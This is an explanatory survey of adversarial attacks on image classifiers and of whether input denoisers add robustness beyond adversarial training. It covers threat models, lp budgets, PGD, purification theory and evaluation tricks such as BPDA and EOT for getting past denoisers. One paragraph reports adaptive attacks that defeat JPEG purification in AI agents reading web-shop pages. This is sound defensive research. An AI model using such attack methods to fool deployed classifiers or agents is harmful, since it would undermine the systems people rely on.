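# Input denoising and adversarial training: does a denoiser make a classifier robust to more kinds of attack?

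## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and input denoising

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "panda". A small, carefully chosen change to the pixels can change the label, even though a person comparing the two pictures notices no difference. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on such inputs. Input denoising tries to remove the change before the picture is classified. A defender can use both, and the question is whether the combination resists more kinds of attack than adversarial training alone.

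Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (where the difference between black and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

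In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained adversarial examples as the result of many tiny input changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if all the weights are equally large, the total typically moves by εm√n, or about 1.7m. Choosing the direction of each shift therefore makes the change about 55 times larger. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is, for example in *Most Convolutional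 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacks the claim covers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For image classifiers, the goal is usually to cause any wrong label, which leaves the threat model to specify what kind of change the attacker may make, how large it may be, and what the attacker knows.

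The attacker's knowledge matters most when there is a denoiser. An oblivious attacker computes the attack on the classifier alone, unaware of the denoiser in front of it. An adaptive white-box attacker knows how both parts work and designs the attack for the two together. Some attackers fall in between, because a defender might withhold the weights, the training data or the random numbers used at test time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm, and be able to send queries. Carlini and colleagues call withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". They go further than the 2018 paper and borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Under this principle the defender may keep fresh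 random numbers secret, like a key, but not the method.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports results for AI agents that read web-shop pages, with JPEG compression as the denoiser. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker took it into account. The sample was small, about 60 cases, but the two uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

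*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats the order in which the attacker and defender move as a separate rule of the game. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender has a great advantage, because it can collect the attack's output and train on it. Research on small image changes normally assumes that the defender commits first, but a test with an oblivious attacker in effect lets the defender move last.

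### Budgets and their geometry

The usual way to limit a change is to cap one measure of its length at a number, ε. Each image in CIFAR-10, the standard small test set, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An $l_\infty$ budget caps the change to each value. An $l_2$ budget caps the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An $l_1$ budget caps the sum of the absolute changes. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 for $l_\infty$, 0.5 for $l_2$ and 12 for $l_1$. The table shows how large a change within each budget can be by each measure.

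| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest $l_2$ length | Largest $l_1$ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| $l_2$, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| $l_1$, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

An attacker with the $l_\infty$ budget can change all 3,072 values by 8/255. That change has an $l_2$ length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, well outside the $l_2$ budget of 0.5. An attacker with the $l_2$ budget can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the $l_\infty$ limit. The $l_1$ budget is enough to flip twelve values from black to white. The set of all changes within a budget is called a ball, and none of these three balls contains another.

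The balls overlap, but real attacks mostly land outside the shared part. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports that none of the adversarial examples from $l_1$ attacks lay in the $l_\infty$ ball, and none from $l_\infty$ attacks lay in the $l_1$ ball. However, on two datasets of simple greyscale images, the $l_2$ examples did fall inside the $l_\infty$ ball.

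The limits are different for larger images. For ImageNet photographs, which researchers usually scale to 224 by 224 pixels, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses limits of 4/255 for $l_\infty$, 2 for $l_2$ and 75 for $l_1$. As with smaller images, an attack within the $l_\infty$ limit can exceed the $l_2$ limit, because changing every value by 4/255 produces a change with an $l_2$ length of about 6.1.

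A defender may want to withstand all three budgets. *RAMP* (2024) uses the union threat model, in which the attacker may pick whichever ball works best for each image. Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack tested. It cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks may succeed on different images.

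### Changes that no budget describes well

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a person, but the $l_2$ distance from the original is large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this observation to build an attack. The attack moves each pixel slightly and penalises differences between neighbouring displacements, so that the image bends smoothly. It succeeded about 99% of the time against two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

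The attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) changes an image's colours by applying one function to all of them, so similar reds, for example, shift together. Each colour can change a lot, but pixels of the same colour must change in the same way. Combined with other attacks, it reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.6%. In a patch attack, the attacker changes a small area of the image arbitrarily and leaves the rest alone.

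An attacker may not need an original image at all. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) give the example of a stop sign manufactured from the start to fool a classifier, perhaps with a different font or size, which any driver would still read as a stop sign. They generated handwritten digits this way to attack a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes within an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.1 could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Of the generated digits that the classifier got wrong, human judges recognised 88.8% as the intended digit. This did not violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing images.

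Gilmer and colleagues doubted that $l_p$ budgets matched any real security problem. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, but doesn't need the changes to be invisible, because viewers will accept a cropped picture. Carlini and colleagues agree that the budgets match real threats poorly, but defend studying them as a well-defined exercise, and argue that a model that fails against small $l_p$ changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. However, passing an $l_\infty$ test is little evidence of robustness to warps or colour changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks absent from training.

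### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and S is the set of permitted changes. The loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for the current parameters. The outer part is the training, which chooses parameters that make this worst loss small on average over the data. If the worst loss is small for an image, no permitted change can fool the classifier on it.

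Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes repeated steps of this form for an $l_\infty$ budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a value was originally 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the value is now 107, the step is 2 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 105 and the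 projection leaves it unchanged. The attack then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process. For an $l_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to the image if its length exceeds the budget.

PGD may miss the change that raises the loss most. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. This is good evidence that gradient-following attacks will seldom do much better on such networks, though it proves nothing about attacks that don't follow gradients. Searching for harmful changes is worth the computation, because random noise is a poor substitute in training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that training a classifier of handwritten digits on one-step attacks cut its error on attacked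 images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random changes of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a given attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 46% robust accuracy under their strongest attacks. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the minimum test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier had 99.5% clean accuracy.

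These results concern the budget used in training, and protection outside it is uneven. Croce and Hein tested a modest CIFAR-10 network trained only on $l_\infty$ attacks. It classified 83.7% of clean images correctly, 48.1% under $l_\infty$ attack, 59.8% under $l_2$ attack and 7.7% under $l_1$ attack, and its union accuracy was also 7.7%. Three more passes through the training data, using the worst of the three attacks for each image, raised union accuracy to 42.2%. But those passes included $l_1$ attacks, so this remedy works for attacks that the defender can list in advance.

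### Denoisers

A denoiser is any step g meant to remove an attack by changing the input before the classifier f receives it. The system then computes f(g(x)), so the attacker has to fool this composite model, not just f. Denoisers come in three families.

Fixed filters apply a set rule. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2018) studies the bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are near and similar in colour. This smooths flat areas but keeps edges sharp, because pixels across an edge differ too much in colour to get much weight. The paper also makes the filter a layer of the network, with strengths that training can adjust, so the bilateral filter is not always fixed.

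Trained denoising networks learn to undo attacks, typically from pairs of attacked and clean images. Generative models, the third family, learn what images in general look like. A defence called purification uses such a model to move an input towards images that the model rates as likely. *NADD* (2026) lists the main types so far, from generative adversarial networks to the now preferred diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step.

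Input denoising is attractive because it need not depend on the attack. A bilateral filter requires no adversarial examples, and a generative model can be trained on clean images alone. Ratzlaff and Li reasoned that natural images consist largely of smooth regions and adversarial changes mostly do not, so smoothing the input should remove the change whatever method produced it. If so, a denoiser could protect against attacks that adversarial training never included. This is less likely for a denoising network trained on attacked images, which may learn to remove only the attacks in its training set.

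The claim that a denoiser helps is also more plausible for some attacks than for others. Scattered $l_1$ changes look like specks, which a filter may well remove. But a gently bent digit is as smooth as the original, and the manufactured stop sign has no clean version to recover. An adaptive attacker can also optimize an attack through the denoiser g. Some denoisers disrupt the gradients that PGD needs without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking), but attackers can get around this with techniques such as BPDA and EOT.

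### With and without the denoiser

The robustness that a denoiser g adds to an adversarially trained classifier f is the difference in robust accuracy between f(g(x)) and f(x), measured separately for each attack on a list. For f(g(x)), the attacker must be able to redesign every attack to target the combined system, under the same budget on the original input. The list needs to include both the attack used in training and unseen ones, such as attacks with other budgets, larger perturbations, warps and colour shifts. In recent work on purification, the unseen attacks often cover just two more norm balls. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for instance, tests denoisers tuned on $l_\infty$ attacks against $l_1$ and $l_2$ attacks.

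Adding a denoiser can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found this in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, which compared the robustness of such classifiers alone and with several denoising networks.

The classifier has to stay the same when testing a denoiser, because changes to the classifier can also change its robustness to unseen attacks. When Singh and colleagues replaced only the first layers of one ImageNet network and trained it in the same way on $l_\infty$ attacks, its robust accuracy under those attacks rose only from 37.1% to 37.6%. Its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.2% under $l_2$ attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under $l_1$ attacks. If they had added a denoiser along with the new layers, readers could easily have attributed the gains to it.

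## What theory says a denoiser can and cannot add

### The min-max problem with a denoiser inside

A denoiser changes the min-max problem of adversarial training in only one place. If $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters θ and $g_\phi$ is the denoiser with parameters φ, the problem for the composite model is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

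The change δ sits inside the brackets of g because the attacker alters the image before the denoiser processes it. The defender still cannot adapt to the attack, because training has already fixed φ, and an informed attacker can compute g's output for any candidate image before choosing one.

The budget S limits the change to the original image, not the change that reaches f, so a denoiser can make an attack larger. When Zhou and colleagues attacked one such system, denoising made the $l_1$ distance between the attacked images and the originals about two and a half times as large.

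A defender can solve the problem for θ, for φ or for both. Training only the classifier suits a fixed filter. The training attacks pass through the filter, and f learns to classify the filtered images. Training only the denoiser suits someone who already has a classifier and wants to keep it unchanged. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) defines the purifier's aim in this case as getting the classifier to give the purified image the same label as it gives the clean original. A purifier that always achieved this would preserve the classifier's mistakes on clean images, so robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy. Training both parts together gives the defender the most freedom.

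Many people who train a denoiser in front of a frozen classifier solve an easier problem than the one above. They compute the training attacks on f alone, so the attacks stay the same throughout training because f never changes. The denoiser learns to clean a fixed set of attacked images, but a later attacker can search for new ones that exploit g.

### The composite model is just another classifier

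Suppose the defender does solve the full problem, and trains both parts. The case that this can or cannot beat ordinary adversarial training runs as follows:

1. The composite takes an image and returns a label, so it is a classifier like any other.
2. Suppose some setting of φ makes g the identity, which returns every image unchanged. Then every classifier f is also available as a composite, and the best composite has a worst-case loss no higher than the best f alone.
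3. Suppose f is flexible enough to represent every composite by itself. Then the best f has a worst-case loss no higher than the best composite.
4. If g can be the identity and f is that flexible, the two best losses are equal, and the denoiser adds nothing on the attacks used in training.

The supposition about f's flexibility is the weakest of these. It holds exactly when f is linear and g is a linear filter, because the combination is then linear too. A denoising network adds layers, and the original f may be too small to reproduce their effect. However, the defender could instead have added those layers to the classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so extra layers might help whether or not they form a denoiser. A fair comparison gives the plain classifier as many parameters as the denoiser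 and classifier combined.

The argument also concerns the best possible loss over all images, which nobody reaches in practice. Real training uses a limited set of images, approximates the worst attack with PGD, and ends wherever gradient descent stops. A denoiser can help with any of these limitations. It may build in a true assumption about images, make optimisation easier, or help the classifier generalise from few examples. It may also add data, if it was trained on images not used to train f, or add computation at inference.

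Many lines may separate two classes perfectly, and the training method determines which one a linear classifier learns. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) sets out the known result that the most robust line is the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training point. A denoiser that steered training towards a wide margin would therefore be useful, even though the plain classifier could have represented the same line.

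Freezing f removes the guarantee that the combination is at least as good as adversarial training. Since g can still be the identity, the best denoiser does no worse than using the same f without one. But a differently trained f might be far more robust, and if the frozen classifier has no robustness at all, beating it does not show that the combination is robust. A powerful enough g could make up for any f, for example by turning every photograph of a cat into the same stock picture of a cat, but then g would be doing the classifying. If the defender trains g only on attacks against f alone, even the guarantee relative to the same f fails, so a denoiser can leave an adversarially trained classifier less robust than before.

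Holding g fixed also removes the guarantee, unless g is reversible. If a blur destroys a detail that separates two classes, f cannot recover it, however it is trained.

### Attacks outside the training budget

So far, the set S of permitted changes has been the same in training and testing. A small worst-case loss on S does not guarantee a small loss under attacks outside S. Two composites can have equal losses on S but very different losses on another set, and training on S does not favor the one with the lower loss there.

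A classifier that is robust to one set of changes is also robust to any set contained in it. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) applies this to norms. At the same ε, the $l_\infty$ budget allows every change that the $l_2$ budget allows, so the worst-case error under $l_2$ attacks cannot be higher than under $l_\infty$ attacks. But the customary $l_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is much larger than the $l_\infty$ one, so this protection covers only the smallest $l_2$ changes.

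An attack in the same norm as the training attack still counts as unseen if its budget is larger. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 has very little robustness at ε = 0.4. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares four robust training methods on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error of the four at an $l_\infty$ budget of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%).

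They also proved that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every budget on the first list and the other has lower error at every budget on the second. Good results at a few budgets therefore do not logically guarantee that a denoiser helps at the rest.

### A two-pixel example

A fixed filter can still add robustness to attacks that were not used in training, as an example with two-pixel images shows. Pixel values give brightness relative to mid-grey, so they can be negative. Both pixels equal a in the first class and −a in the second, where a is positive. A linear classifier computes the score 3x₁ + x₂ and chooses the first class if the score is positive. A clean image of the first class scores 4a, and the attacker has to bring the score down to zero.

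The smallest change that does this is the robust radius, and for linear classifiers there is an exact formula, which Risse and colleagues prove:

$$r_p = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Here w holds the weights and b is a constant, zero in this example. The formula divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights for an $l_\infty$ attack, by the Euclidean norm of the weights for an $l_2$ attack, and by the largest absolute weight for an $l_1$ attack. With weights of 3 and 1, the radii are 4a/4, 4a/√10 and 4a/3, respectively.

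If a filter in front of the classifier replaces both pixels with their average, clean images pass through unchanged and still score 4a, but the score as a function of the original pixels becomes 2x₁ + 2x₂.

| Attack | Radius with weights (3, 1) | Radius after averaging, weights (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | a | a |
| $l_2$ | 1.26a | 1.41a |
| $l_1$ | 1.33a | 2a |

Without the filter, an $l_1$ attacker puts the whole change on the first pixel, where each unit lowers the score by 3. With the filter, each unit lowers the score by only 2, on either pixel. An $l_\infty$ attacker lowers both pixels equally, so averaging leaves the change intact. The radii in the last column are the best any classifier could have for both classes, because changes of those sizes reach the midpoint between the classes.

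The loss in adversarial training with an $l_\infty$ budget does not favour this improvement. If the budget ε is smaller than a, the worst attack leaves a score of (w₁ + w₂)(a − ε), which is 4(a − ε) for both sets of weights, so any loss computed from the score is the same. Weights of 4 and 0 would also give the same loss, although their radius is only a in all three norms. Gradient descent can still end with equal weights if it starts with them, because on these data each step changes both weights by the same amount.

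A fixed averaging filter makes the composite's weights equal whatever weights f learns, and these equal weights give the extra $l_2$ and $l_1$ robustness.

Suppose instead that the filter is trainable, with a strength t from 0 (no filtering) to 1 (full averaging). When it is placed in front of the original classifier, the composite has weights of 3 − t and 1 + t, which add up to 4 at every strength. The $l_\infty$ loss therefore does not depend on t, and its gradient does not push training to keep the filter on. Any slight benefit from sharper images would be enough to switch it off. If f is trainable too, it can also cancel a partial filter. For example, a classifier with weights of 4 and 0 behind a half-strength filter produces a composite with weights of 3 and 1 again.

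A defender who knows to expect $l_1$ attacks doesn't need the filter, because the training loss can include them. The training method in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* pushes decision boundaries beyond a chosen $l_1$ distance and a chosen $l_\infty$ distance from each training image. Together, these two distances give guarantees for every $l_p$ norm in between. In the two-pixel example, requiring an $l_1$ radius of 2a forces the weights to be equal.

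The benefit of averaging depends on neighbouring pixels having similar values in clean images. If one class had pixels a and −a and the other had −a and a, the filter would turn every image into the same grey, and the classifier could not tell the classes apart.

Linear classifiers are also unusually simple. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots a classifier's error against the size of the budget, and shows that switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve for a linear classifier but can change its shape for a non-linear one. In real networks, $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ robustness are not always at odds. In tests by Risse and colleagues, one method produced more robustness under both norms when it targeted $l_\infty$ attacks than when it targeted $l_2$ attacks.

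### Random denoisers

Some denoisers add random noise or choose random transformations, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. This seems to contradict the claim that the composite is just another classifier. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, resolve the difficulty by averaging. Their denoiser T takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards images that a generative model rates as likely, and they define the defended classifier as

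$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(T(x))]$$

The average output over all possible random runs is fixed, but a computer can only estimate it by running many copies. Hill and colleagues found images whose labels varied with about 10 copies but were consistently correct with about 150, so a wrong label from a single run does not prove that an attack worked.

A majority vote over a fixed list of random draws also turns a randomized classifier into a deterministic one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough draws, the deterministic classifier's worst-case loss stays close to the randomized one's. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker.

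For problems with two classes, *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) proves that for any random classifier, including one that adds noise to its input, some deterministic classifier outperforms it. The result doesn't extend to more classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data on which switching to a random classifier significantly lowers the best achievable worst-case error. They also identified three conditions the data must meet before randomness can help, so these cases may be uncommon.

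### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that random preprocessing protects a classifier only by changing its outputs. They call a classifier F invariant to a random transformation t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input and every random draw. If F is invariant, adding the preprocessing leaves the function unchanged and so provides no protection. Yet defenders usually train the classifier for invariance, because otherwise the preprocessing would hurt clean accuracy.

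Their worked example has a single number x as its input. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x follows a normal distribution centred on the label with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift x by up to 1. The defence then goes through four stages:

1. With no defence, the best classifier is sgn(x), which answers +1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative.
2. The defender adds a random number r, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier still has its cut-off at zero, although the data have moved to the right.
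3. The defender retrains on the noisy data, which moves the cut-off to 1.
4. The defender runs the classifier many times and takes a majority vote. The noise cancels out, and the vote converges to sgn(x), the classifier from before the defence.

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Their formulas also give the usual robust accuracy, which is a share of all inputs. The table shows both measures, along with the usual robust accuracy for an attacker who can shift x by only 0.5.

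| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sgn(x) | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| sgn(x + r) | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| sgn(x + r − 1) | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |

By their measure, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, the noise raises robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%, and restoring clean accuracy removes the gain. Robust accuracy, the usual measure, is exactly 50% of all inputs at every stage. Their measure rises only because the noise makes the classifier wrong, even without an attack, on many of the inputs that the attack would have changed. Against the weaker attacker, the noise lowers robust accuracy, except when ε is above 1, where it raises it only towards the 50% that random guessing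 would achieve.

Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, moving the cut-off towards 1 always makes the defended classifier agree more often with the undefended one and leaves fewer of its correct answers intact under attack. The majority vote completes both changes. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* lists the assumptions: the noise is added to the input, the classifier can adjust only its cut-off, voting comes last, and the noise and the attack have the sizes given above. The general observation about perfect invariance does not depend on these assumptions, but the step-by-step trade-off is proved only for this example.

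Their experiments on photographs support the same conclusion. One defence, BaRT, applies a random selection of transformations such as blurring, swirling and adding noise. They tested it with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%.

Results with plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 are less clear-cut. At a noise level of 0.25, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%, but the success rate of attacks aimed at one particular wrong label also rose, from 1.1% to 29.5%. The initial 1.1% is little evidence of security, since a classifier with 14.7% accuracy is barely better than guessing among ten classes. After fine-tuning, more noise still made these attacks less successful. Their success rate was 63.1% at a noise level of 0.12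 and 12.3% at 1, while clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.7%. Unlike the classifier in the worked example, the networks did not simply return to their undefended state. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on noisy images changes the whole network and not just a cut-off.

In their summary for a wider audience, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who can send only a few queries. They found no evidence that random preprocessing works against an attacker with full knowledge, except in randomised smoothing, which uses noise to certify a prediction.

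The trade-off is a weaker argument against denoisers in general, because it doesn't distinguish between clean and attacked inputs. A useful denoiser would preserve the labels of clean images and change the labels of attacked ones, and Gao and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid the trade-off. This is impossible in their one-number example, because an input of 0.5 might be a clean member of one class or an attacked member of the other, and no preprocessing can distinguish the two. In the two-pixel example, however, an attack on one pixel makes the pixels disagree, which never happens in a clean image, and averaging uses that difference.

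They also extended the argument to DiffPure, a purification defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. They reasoned that if the model removed the noise perfectly, the classifier would be fully invariant and as vulnerable as before. That follows only if purification preserves the labels of attacked images as well as clean ones, and they lacked the computing power to test it. Their fine-tuning also did not include adversarial examples. If an adversarially trained classifier became invariant to its denoiser, it would keep the robustness it had learned, and the denoiser would be redundant.

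## How to test a classifier that has a denoiser in front of it

### Failed attacks and gradient masking

Theory allows that a denoiser could help, but only attacks on real systems can show whether a particular one does. An attack can fail either because no permitted change to the input fools the composite model, or because such a change exists and the attack missed it. The model is robust only in the first case, but the measured accuracy is the same in both.

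Gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, is a common cause of missed attacks. It can stop PGD even though the adversarial examples remain. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by 100 is an extreme example. This doesn't change which score is highest, so every label stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But if the correct class used to lead by 2, it now leads by 200, and the probability of any other class is about $e^{-200}$, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the usual loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

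Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found much the same flaw in a published defence. It adjusts each image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it chose first. This almost never changes the label, so it cannot add real robustness, but it flattens the loss that attacks rely on. The defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.2%. Under an attack that used only the predicted labels, the classifier's accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

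### Recovering a usable gradient

The first thing to try is to differentiate through the whole composite. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The last factor is the classifier's gradient, computed at the denoised image. The matrix $J_g(x)$ holds the derivatives of each output value of the denoiser with respect to each input value, and it converts the classifier's gradient into a gradient with respect to the original image. If every step of g is differentiable, standard software computes the full gradient automatically. One purifier had a reported robust accuracy of 69.7% when its developers tested it with an approximate gradient, although they could have computed the exact one. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient, averaged over 200 random runs at each step, and measured 33.7%.

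Some denoisers have no useful derivative. Suppose a filter rounds each value on the 0–255 scale to the nearest multiple of 16. Both 107 and 108 become 112, so a small change to the input usually has no effect on the output, and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real filter to compute the output, but uses the derivatives of a similar, smoother function to compute the gradient. A denoised image looks much like the original, so the identity function is often a good enough substitute. The attacker then uses the classifier's gradient at the denoised image as the gradient at the original.

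The identity function is a cruder substitute for a purifier that changes the image over many steps. Croce and colleagues attacked one such purifier by averaging the gradients at all its intermediate images. Its robust accuracy was 51.0% in the original tests and 3.7% under this attack.

Random denoisers need EOT (expectation over transformation). If r stands for the random numbers drawn in one run, the attacker averages over n runs:

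$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f(g_{r_i}(x))\big)$$

The random error in this average is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) observed in *DiffBreak* that earlier tests of diffusion denoisers used few runs, partly because the standard attack software processed them one at a time. They also found coding errors in earlier gradient calculations that had made these denoisers look more robust than they were. Instead of using EOT, a tester can fix the random numbers at each step of the attack, which makes the denoiser deterministic for that step.

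### Attacks that need no gradients

A tester should also use attacks that don't rely on the full system's gradients, since masking can make those gradients misleading. The Square attack changes square patches of the image at random and uses only the classifier's scores to decide which changes to keep. RayS needs only the predicted label. A transfer attack computes the changes on another model, often the same classifier without its denoiser, and tries them on the full system.

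Transferring AutoAttack's images from one model to another can overstate a defence's robustness. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking. If that model is already robust, most of the returned images are clean, and those the defence classifies correctly count towards its robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues showed this with an adversarially trained classifier that had 53.9% robust accuracy. Adding a layer that solves a differential equation appeared to raise this to 60.9% under attacks transferred by AutoAttack. When they instead transferred the highest-loss images, whether or not these had fooled the first model, accuracy with the layer was 52.2%, slightly lower than without it.

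### What AutoAttack covers

As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, the four attacks in AutoAttack are:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, aiming for any wrong label. Auto-PGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that doesn't change when all the class scores are multiplied by the same number. The trick of multiplying scores by 100 doesn't work against this loss.
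3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a particular wrong class.
4. Square, described above.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are fixed, so developers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones, and results from different papers are comparable. But this also means AutoAttack cannot adapt to a defence it was not designed for.

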